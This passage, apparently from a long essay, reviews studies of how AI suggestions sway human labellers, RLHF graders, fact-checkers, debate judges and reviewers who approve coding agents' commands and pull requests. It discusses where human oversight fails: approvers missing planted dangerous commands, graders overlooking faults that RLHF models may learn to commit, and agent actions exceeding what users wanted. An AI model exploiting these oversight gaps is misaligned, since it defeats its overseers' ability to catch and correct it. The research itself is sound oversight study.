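| Slip such as two confused digits | 18% |
| Value from the wrong year or emissions category | about 23% |
| Value that broke the rules in the instructions | 69% |

Participants accepted about a third of the four errors, if those were a slip, a wrong year, a wrong category and a broken rule. They probably accepted some because the errors were hard to spot, not because they deferred to the AI. One figure, from BlackBerry's report, was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% accepted it, so participants were quite willing to contradict the AI. The experiment had no group working without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the participants' mistakes the suggestions caused.

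Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three figures made a meaningful difference, but attitudes to AI did. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those sceptical of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures. They also rejected more correct ones, but four of the seven figures in the experiment were wrong, so people who rejected a lot had an advantage. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the sceptics might well have done worse than the enthusiasts.

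### When disagreeing takes more work

Without the typing requirement, participants could accept or reject a figure with one click. When rejecting a figure also required them to find the right one in the table and type it in, they rejected fewer. Survey researchers have long seen a similar effect in people who start answering "no" once they learn that a "yes" brings follow-up questions.

The regression in Beck's dissertation implies that, averaged over the other conditions, the requirement raised the odds of accepting a wrong figure by about 24% and lowered the odds of rejecting a right one by about 28%. The two effects nearly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it (p = 0.028), and the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for participants' characteristics.

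A simple model explains why both errors changed. Suppose a participant values a correct decision at 40 seconds of her time, and typing a correction takes 20 seconds. If p is the probability she gives to the figure being wrong, rejecting is worth 40p − 20 and accepting is worth 40(1 − p). Rejecting is the better choice only if p is above 75%. If rejecting took no extra time, she would reject whenever p was above 50%. The extra work leads her to accept figures she thinks are probably wrong, but it also stops her from objecting on weak grounds.

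Wrong rejections may also have fallen because participants who went back to the table for the right value found that the AI's value was correct. The experiment can't separate this explanation from reluctance to type.

Equal accuracy also doesn't make the two conditions equally good for a labelling project. If an annotator wrongly rejects a label, someone has to supply a replacement and may notice the mistake, but a wrong label she accepts goes straight into the data.

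### Labels that moved towards the model

Unlike the emissions figures, which had right answers, many labels are matters of interpretation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) studied 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19. Online annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism", and could apply several to the same quote. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

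A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels as a plain list, a list marked as coming from AI, or highlights on the answer options. Another group saw a list from Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. The researchers scored each model against the labels people had given, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that the model finds.

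| | Without suggestions | With the model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that most annotators also gave | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five annotators gave | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1's average F1 score | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The models' answers were the same in both columns, so the scores rose only because the human labels changed. The change in the last row would matter to a health department. Basing decisions on data was the least common personal motive for vaccination decisions when annotators saw no suggestions, but it tied for second when they saw GPT-4's list.

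Annotators who see the same model suggestion may agree only because they all followed it. Their agreement is therefore a poor sign that the labels are reliable, although researchers usually treat agreement between annotators that way.

The shift also occurred among annotators who saw a plain list and had to tick every label themselves, so that agreeing took no fewer clicks than disagreeing. The list still saved them the work of deciding which of 20 labels applied, and an interface can't easily make that effort equal for agreeing and disagreeing.

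Labelling the list as AI-generated made little difference, which suggests that people would have followed a plausible list from any source. But the source can matter in other tasks. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, attributed to either an AI or a person. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when the score was too harsh, the unfairness remaining after review was 22% larger under the AI label. The label made no significant difference when the score was too lenient.

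In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although part of the increase came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Pre-annotation saves more time when labelling by hand is laborious. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), 18 people marked where actions began and ended in videos, and most were faster with a model's draft. They saved the most time when they could submit the draft unchanged, but those labels also provide the least evidence of what a person would have said unaided.

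The suggestions may have improved the labels, since an unaided annotator choosing from 20 options may overlook some that apply. The two models also agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the unaided annotators, perhaps because both noticed things that people missed, or because both understood the labels differently from people. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert answers that could settle this. Even if the suggestions helped, an F1 of 0.79 would overstate how well GPT-4 predicts the labels people choose without seeing its answer.

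### A worked example of the circularity

Suppose 1,000 comments are each either abusive or not, and Model A labels 800 of them correctly. Annotators review its labels to create a test set. They keep all its correct labels but also accept 60% of its 200 errors, so the test set contains 120 wrong labels, all copied from Model A. Model A's labels match the test set on 920 comments, so it scores 92% instead of 80%. In general, a model with accuracy a will score a + (1 − a)k if reviewers keep its correct labels and accept a share k of its errors.

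Model B is better, with 900 correct labels, and its errors are unrelated to those in the test set. On the 880 comments with correct test labels, it gets 792 right. On the other 120, it matches the test label only when it makes the same mistake as Model A, which happens 12 times, so it scores 80%. The table compares this test set with three others, assuming that an unaided annotator is wrong on 10% of comments, independently of both models.

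| How people made the test labels | Wrong test labels | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 | 80% | 90% |
| Reviewing Model A's labels | 120 | 92% | 80% |
| Labelling unaided | 100 | 74% | 82% |
| Labelling unaided, then a perfect arbiter settles disagreements with Model A | 20 | 82% | 88% |

The reviewed and unaided test sets contain about the same number of errors, but only the reviewed set ranks the worse model first. Errors unrelated to either model lower both scores, while errors copied from Model A raise its score and lower the other model's. Training on the reviewed labels can make this worse, because a new version of Model A that learned to reproduce them perfectly would score 100% and still be wrong on 120 comments.

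A model can also influence test labels that annotators write without seeing its answers. *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of car adverts, compared its annotators with a language model and removed the two, out of 44, who disagreed with it most clearly. It replaced their 30 records with the model's labels, and agreement between people and the model rose from 0.687 to 0.693, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The project had good reason to remove them, because both had plainly misunderstood the task, and one or both had matched the word "alarm" to a steering wheel. But a project that routinely dropped annotators for disagreeing with a model would raise the model's score whether or not those annotators were accurate.

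### Remedies, and the evidence for them

A project can measure the inflation by having people label a random subset without suggestions. If Model A's true score is 80%, a subset of 200 comments gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5.5 percentage points either side, which is narrow enough to show that 92% is too high. But the unaided labels need to be accurate. An annotator who is wrong on 10% of comments would give Model A a score of 74%, and the project would attribute the whole gap to the suggestions when her errors caused part of it. The evidence for this remedy is strong, because the control group in the study by Schroeder and colleagues was in effect such a subset and showed a difference of more than 0.3 in F1.

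Unaided labels can also help correct the rest. *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023), which deals with ambiguous images, models annotators as accepting a proposed label automatically in some share A of cases. If they otherwise choose as they would unaided, then

share choosing the label unaided = (share choosing it when proposed − A) / (1 − A)

If 88% choose a proposed label and A is 0.4, about 80% would have chosen it unaided. This corrects the overall share but can't identify which individual labels are wrong, and an error in A carries over into the result.

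Another remedy is the human-first design, which hides the suggestion until the annotator has entered a label. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset about what people's remarks reveal about them, used this design because of the risk of anchoring. An expert then reviewed cases where annotators and the model disagreed. The model had flagged some remarks that annotators overlooked, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign of a vegetarian speaker. The project did not compare this order with showing suggestions first, so the trial with trainee teachers, where answering first made people harder to mislead, is better evidence. A drawback of hiding suggestions is that it gives up most of the time they might save.

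Reviewing only disagreements takes less work than relabelling everything, and in the worked example it gives the best labels of the three imperfect methods. It slightly favours the model because nobody looks at the errors that people and the model share. It also depends on an arbiter who isn't swayed by the model. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes work on ImageNet in which annotators looked again at difficult images where GPT-4o had disagreed with them. In about half of the cases, they adopted its label or added it to their own. Many of these changes were probably corrections, but a third person who didn't know which label came from the model would have been a better judge.

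Beck and colleagues recommend that one group of annotators judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that accepting and rejecting are equally easy. They did not test this arrangement. In their experiment, participants without the typing requirement accepted fewer wrong figures but rejected more right ones. A second group could restore the right figures, so the final labels might be better than in either condition, though this would take more labour. Equal effort would not have prevented the shift that a plain list of suggestions caused.

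A model can also save labour without annotators seeing its labels. In one method in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), a model filtered out some search results, and assessors judged the rest without seeing its labels. Their judgments were independent, but nobody checked the results the model had removed.

All of these remedies cost money, and developers often use a system's own output or data as the test answers because they can't afford human annotators. *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026) calls this circularity "a function of budget". Test sets are usually much smaller than training sets, so a developer who can pay for only a few thousand unaided labels should use them for the test set and let annotators see the model's suggestions when they label the training data. The model may still learn some of the errors annotators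 copy from those suggestions, but the test can reveal them.

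## People who grade model answers: AI critics, evidence and verdicts

Annotators who label comments or quotes could do the whole task without a model's help, but people who grade a model's answers often could not. Developers need these grades for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict the grades and the first model is trained to produce answers with high predicted grades. Random grading mistakes do limited harm because they partly cancel out. But if graders regularly overlook one kind of fault, training won't penalize it, and the model may learn to commit it more often if that makes its answers look better.

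RLHF relies on answers being easier to judge than to write. This holds for a short letter, but a grader may need an hour to check a program, or may not know enough to check it at all. Laboratories therefore give graders a second AI, which might look up evidence, point out faults or suggest a grade.

The grader has to read the model's answer, but a laboratory can keep her judgment of it independent of the AI critic's opinion. The critic also needs to be independent of the model, because a critic that makes the same mistakes as the model will tend to miss them.

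### Critics trained on planted bugs

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), by William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, was an early test of AI critics. Labellers looked for faults in summaries, with or without a model's criticisms. With the criticisms, they reported more faults and gave lower ratings in about the same time. Most of the extra faults were minor, but the number of serious ones also rose.

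Assisted labellers took most of the faults they reported from the model's list, and they edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they used. They took about as many faults from the list as unaided labellers found in total, so they must have added fewer of their own than unaided labellers found. Perhaps they noticed the same faults and accepted the model's wording, or they looked less hard once they had a list.

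OpenAI then trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code, as described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). A contractor who can't find the bugs in a program can't tell whether a review has found them, so the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also ran an existing critic on the altered code, and were asked to choose bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. The same contractors then ranked three AI reviews alongside their own description of the bugs, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

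For comparison, contractors from the pool that graded ChatGPT's answers reviewed code themselves. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, graders who didn't know who had written each review preferred the AI-written reviews to the contractors' in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' poor results mainly to their shorter reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

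Other contractors worked with CriticGPT, whose comments were already in the review form when they opened it. They could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own. Their reviews covered more of the serious problems than those of unaided contractors, and about as many as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those of unaided contractors. Contractors often kept or deleted comments but added new ones less often, so they mainly filtered out false alarms. They might have added more if they had reviewed the code before seeing CriticGPT's comments, but the researchers did not test that order.

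Filtering is useful because the critic can find more bugs only by making more claims. The researchers generated 28 candidate reviews of each program and chose the one with the highest sum of its quality score and a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus produced longer reviews, which caught more real bugs but also invented more. For a given number of invented bugs, contractors with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than CriticGPT alone could at any setting. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for RLHF, since finding out would have required training a separate model on the grades from each setting.

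They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one grader had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the criticism in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Without any criticism to read, other graders gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

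The first group saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the fourfold difference does not show that its criticisms made people four times better at noticing faults. If CriticGPT had flagged a quarter of the answers, including all of the bad 6%, then 24% of the flagged answers would have been bad enough for an unaided grader to notice. In that case, CriticGPT would still have helped by choosing which answers deserve a second look. Some contractors may also have accepted faults that CriticGPT invented.

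OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reported that people with CriticGPT outperformed those without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit. The company had begun working to build such critics into its grading process. Later research has paid more attention to what graders do when the AI helping them is wrong.

### Sending only the doubtful sentences to people

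In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked trained fact-checkers to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to users was accurate. The researchers then built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

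They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority, from 50% to 100%. This confidence predicted its accuracy fairly well.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. Raters recruited online were right on 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human vote on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy. This is only 1.6 points better than the AI alone because the human majority got only about 30 more of the 280 sentences right than the AI did.

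This is delegation, as in the chest X-ray research. The raters had no help on the doubtful sentences. The next question was whether the AI's work could help them on those sentences, where its verdicts were least reliable.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues showed nine groups of raters different parts of the AI's output, while a tenth group worked unaided. Each group had about 72 people. The table shows the raters' individual accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences. The figures marked "about" follow from the published averages and odds ratios.

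| What raters saw from the AI | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | about 46% | about 69% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the verdict was right and worst when it was wrong. In the last two rows, their odds of a correct rating when the AI was wrong were about half those of unaided raters (p < 0.001). They still over-relied on the AI even though the interface displayed warnings in several places that the verdict could be incorrect, and the confidence score was low on all these sentences.

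Showing raters only the AI's verdict, without evidence, reasoning or a confidence score, did less harm and did not significantly lower their accuracy when the AI was wrong. The reasoning may have persuaded raters more than the verdict did, since it gave them an argument as well as an answer.

Showing raters the search results and quotations the AI had selected as evidence helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Raters still have to work out what the quotations imply, and the quotations can be sound even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. The AI could not make them up, because a program checked that they came word for word from the search results. The AI's selection seems to have mattered, because raters who saw only the raw search results did no better than unaided ones (68.7%). But this means the AI influenced what raters read, and a one-sided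 selection could have misled them even without a verdict from the AI.

The best display depends on how often the AI is right. If raters respond to right and wrong verdicts as they did in the table, evidence alone gives better results than evidence with reasoning and a verdict when the AI is right on less than about 74% of sentences. Above 74%, showing the reasoning and verdict as well gives better results, but above 76% the AI alone does better than raters with either display. On these figures, a laboratory should show raters the verdict only where the AI's accuracy is between about 74% and 76%. It should let the AI decide where accuracy is higher and give raters only the evidence where it is lower.

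It is less certain that evidence helps graders than that verdicts harm them. The improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% has a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group. If none of the nine kinds of help had any effect, at least one would produce a p-value that low by chance nearly a fifth of the time, assuming the comparisons are independent. The finding of over-reliance is strong enough to hold after allowing for the number of comparisons.

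Paying raters for accuracy did not stop the AI's errors from misleading them. In a further experiment, raters who got at least 80% of their ratings right earned a bonus equal to an hour's pay. When the AI was wrong, the odds of being right for raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were a third of those for unaided raters offered the same bonus.

The benefits also faded with practice. The table gives accuracy over all 1,918 sentences. The AI decided the sentences on which its confidence was high, and a majority of raters decided the other 280.

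| Raters and the help they received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First experiment, no help | 89.3% |
| Later experiment, evidence | 91.3% |
| Practised raters, no help | 90.3% |
| Practised raters, evidence | 90.5% |
| Practised raters, evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may reflect practice rather than evidence, because the second figure comes from an experiment open to people who had taken part before. When practised raters worked with and without evidence in the same period, the difference was only 0.2 points. Showing the full output now lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). A laboratory that chose its display by testing newcomers could therefore be using the wrong one a few months later, once its raters had gained practice.

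### Fewer corrections of the AI's mistakes

Two studies from 2026, both led by Rishub Jain, one of the DeepMind study's first authors, tried other kinds of help on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions on general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. On 191 questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, people saw its two most likely answers, each with an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. People had mostly learned to accept the AI's good answers, since their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had right and by 5.3 points, which was not significant, on those it had wrong.

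The researchers also had the AI split questions into smaller ones and give people the ones it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but had no effect on detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Many items were typical of safety work, such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model had lied. Committees of three unaided raters were right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, but they often got different items right. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

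Other committees saw three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence. The researchers hoped this would keep the committees from deferring to a single answer. The table converts the results to items per 1,000.

| | Unaided committees right | Committees with three AI answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right (653 items) | 498 | 546 |
| Sonnet wrong (347 items) | 127 | 71 |
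| Total | 625 | 617 |

The totals are nearly the same, but the committees with help corrected only 71 of Sonnet's errors, compared with 127 for unaided committees. A laboratory that used people specifically to catch the AI's errors would have lost almost half of their value by giving them this help. Showing raters Sonnet's alternative answers did little good. On a test of detecting lies, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but one of its other two answers was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They did not know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they must have found a wrong answer or its explanation more convincing.

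A second method, in which Gemini divided the task and filled in many of the parts, raised overall accuracy to 64.5%. But on items that Gemini had got wrong, committees' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Both kinds of help also made committees worse at recognising detailed unsafe plans. They correctly identified 89.7% of these plans unaided, 81.2% with Sonnet's answers and 84.9% with Gemini's help.

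Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the change. The assistants also could not search the web, which made their help worse than it could have been. On one set of factual questions, accuracy fell by 26 points when people saw Sonnet's answers.

Neither study combined human and AI answers by confidence as successfully as the DeepMind team. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points over the AI alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help. Even with the best rule for each, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. A perfect rule would have gained more than ten points, but the AI's confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones well enough. The DeepMind team had also chosen its 62% threshold using the same sentences on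 which it measured the gain, which tends to inflate the result. The later studies tested their thresholds on new items.

Shi and colleagues suggest showing graders evidence without a verdict, or having them answer before they see any advice. They tested neither, so the evidence for human-first grading still comes mainly from experiments with doctors, trainee teachers and lay people.

### Two opposed critics

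A grader who sees only one AI's argument has little to compare it with. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AIs defend opposing answers and criticise each other's arguments, and a person decides between them. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who could not find the flaw herself could recognise it once an opponent pointed it out. The judge still sees the AIs' verdicts, but she can't defer to both because they contradict each other.

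One group in the DeepMind study saw two AI arguments, one that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but it did not improve their accuracy, which was 64.9%, against 67.3% without help. That difference could be due to chance. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it. The researchers had also not trained the model to argue both sides.

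In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested longer debates in experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each participant chose a statement before reading one debate, as in a human-first design, and chose again afterwards.

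Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). In a comparison condition called consultancy, participants could question a single AI that argued for one of the two statements. The AI argued for the wrong statement in half of the sessions. Accuracy in this condition barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Participants chose between two statements, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Those in the debate condition started almost nine points below that, so their accuracy would have risen by that much even if the debates had merely confused everyone into guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which gives the final figure a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%. The debates changed people's minds, more often for the better than for the worse, but this result alone does not show that people ended up better than chance.

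The comparison with consultancy is similarly uncertain. The final accuracies differ by about nine points, but the confidence interval runs from about −6 to 24 if the consultancy group had 80 people, as its percentages suggest. Combining several people's votes and weighting some more than others worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. A laboratory that wants to use debate would probably do better with several judges per question than with one.

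Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, since each could quote passages the other had left out. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Graders of difficult AI output may be in either position. A debater can point to a line of code the grader missed, but it can't easily give her the expertise to see why the line is wrong.

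Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI is cheaper but seems less reliable. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which studies AI judges, cites research that compared debate with other forms of oversight in four games. Debate worked best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised AI became stronger.

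### Critics that favour their own output

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the group holds the models to the same standards as its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met those standards on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. An AI critic with the same preference would be too lenient towards answers from its own model, and a grader who relied on it would approve faults that she might have questioned on her own.

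A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes several attempts to separate bias from real differences in quality. Epoch's finding is harder to explain this way, because the human work was better by Epoch's standards. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controls for quality by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank other models give the same answer. Every model tested ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did. Blinding works well for people, but concealing which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the models seem to favour something in the text itself.

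It is less clear whether the preference extends to other models from the same developer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that models ranked answers from their own family too favourably by about the same amount, but that average includes each model's ratings of its own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that judge text about images, found a positive bias in nine of 12 pairings of different models based on Qwen, Alibaba's model family. If positive and negative results were equally likely for each pairing, nine or more would be positive about 7% of the time.

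*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found instead that models tend to favour model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If so, a laboratory would not escape the bias by using a critic from another company. The results of Shi and colleagues also suggest that changing companies only partly solves the problem. Sonnet's errors correlated with Gemini's at 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and those of either model. A critic from another company may still be better than one from the same family, but it is a poor substitute for a human grader who judges independently.

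CriticGPT is only limited evidence that a critic from the same family works well. It and ChatGPT started from the same partly trained model, but neither of the two sets of bugs that OpenAI used could reveal a blind spot that both models shared with human graders. People had inserted the bugs in one set, so ChatGPT had not made those mistakes. The other set contained ChatGPT's real mistakes, but only those that a human grader had already caught. Both sets therefore lacked the most worrying faults for RLHF, which are the ones that the model makes, the critic misses and the grader cannot see.

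Finding faults is also a different task from ranking answers. A model that ranks its own program too highly might still find a bug in it when told to look for one, especially after training like CriticGPT's. The laboratory research on self-preference measured rankings and scores, so it is a reason to test a critic from the same family as the model it reviews, but it does not show that the critic will fail.

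Even an unbiased critic can make graders less independent of one another if they all use it. In a small study of academic peer review, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, working separately, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is weak evidence, and the original reviewers may have been unusually divided. As with annotators who see the same suggested labels, closer agreement would not show that the grades were more accurate.

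To test for shared blind spots, a laboratory needs mistakes that were found without a grader or a related model. For code, it could use programs that graders approved but that later failed in use. It could then run critics from several model families on these programs and count how many of the known faults each one finds. Graders should review some of the programs with the critic's comments and others without them, because even a critic that finds more faults may make its users less likely to notice the ones it misses.

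## People who approve the code and actions of AI agents

Approving an AI agent's request takes effect at once, whereas a grader's verdict affects how a model behaves after training. An agent is a model that can act, for example by editing files or running commands, and many agents write software. They usually need a person's approval at two points. During the work, a permission prompt shows the person a command to approve or reject before it runs. At the end, the agent submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a program, which someone can review before merging it into the shared code.

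Approval of an agent's code and approval of its actions are both AI-first designs. Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an agent to add refunds. An hour later she has 40 changed files, the agent's report that all tests pass, and a button to merge. She sees a finished answer before she has thought much about how refunds should work. She can accept it with one click, but to reject it she has to find a fault and explain it.

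### How often people say yes

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and these high rates don't prove that users are careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which was built to block dangerous actions, approves about 99% of requests, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*.

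A deliberately planted error is more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic also ran its automated check, called auto mode, on the same commands. The figures in this table were calculated from the published totals.

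| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The testers would have added so little because they caught only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

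On these figures, delegating approvals to the AI looks much better than asking a person to click through them. But Anthropic was arguing for its own product, the testers weren't risking their own code, and clearly dangerous commands are the easiest kind for an automated check to catch. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

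The testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would explain the drop, but so would a difference between testers, if those who reached 50 prompts had been clicking fastest from the start.

Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply technical context or corrections (32%),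 and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow or doing too much, so interruptions measure steering as well as vigilance. People who dislike the product also tend to leave before their 750th session, so the comparison is partly between different kinds of user.

Users might consider each approval request more carefully if they received fewer. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI, 720 would have needed a user's approval under the manual setting. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of the seven cases, which left three for the user. At 20 seconds per request, the user would spend one minute on approvals instead of four hours. However, the user would have no chance to catch a request that the AI wrongly approved.

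### Who reviews an agent's pull request

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and people had reviewed only 16%. These figures alone don't show that people neglect agents' code, so the table compares agents' and people's pull requests within the projects that received both.

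| Recorded reviewers | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| AI only | 41% | 35% |
| People only | 6% | 17% |
| Both | 24% | 14% |

In these projects, people reviewed about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of other people's, but an AI reviewer usually took part too when an agent wrote the code. A missing review doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since a project's owner can read and merge it without leaving a comment.

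People also commented differently on agents' pull requests. About 26% of their comments were instructions to an AI, such as fixing a failing test, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. Reviewers who ask why a line is there have at least begun to form their own view of it, but *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that attempts to understand the code made up only 17% of reviewers' comments on agents' code, compared with 31% on human-written code.

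Reviewers seem to become more lenient towards agents over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents during 2025. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so the rise was not just a general increase in leniency.

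Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But I would expect the same correlation if the trust were justified, because reviewers who find nothing wrong have nothing to comment on.

The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

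The evidence that labelling code as AI-written keeps reviewers alert is weak. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments. However, engineers rated identical code higher when they believed a senior colleague had written it, so reviewers may judge an agent's work more favourably if a senior engineer submits it.

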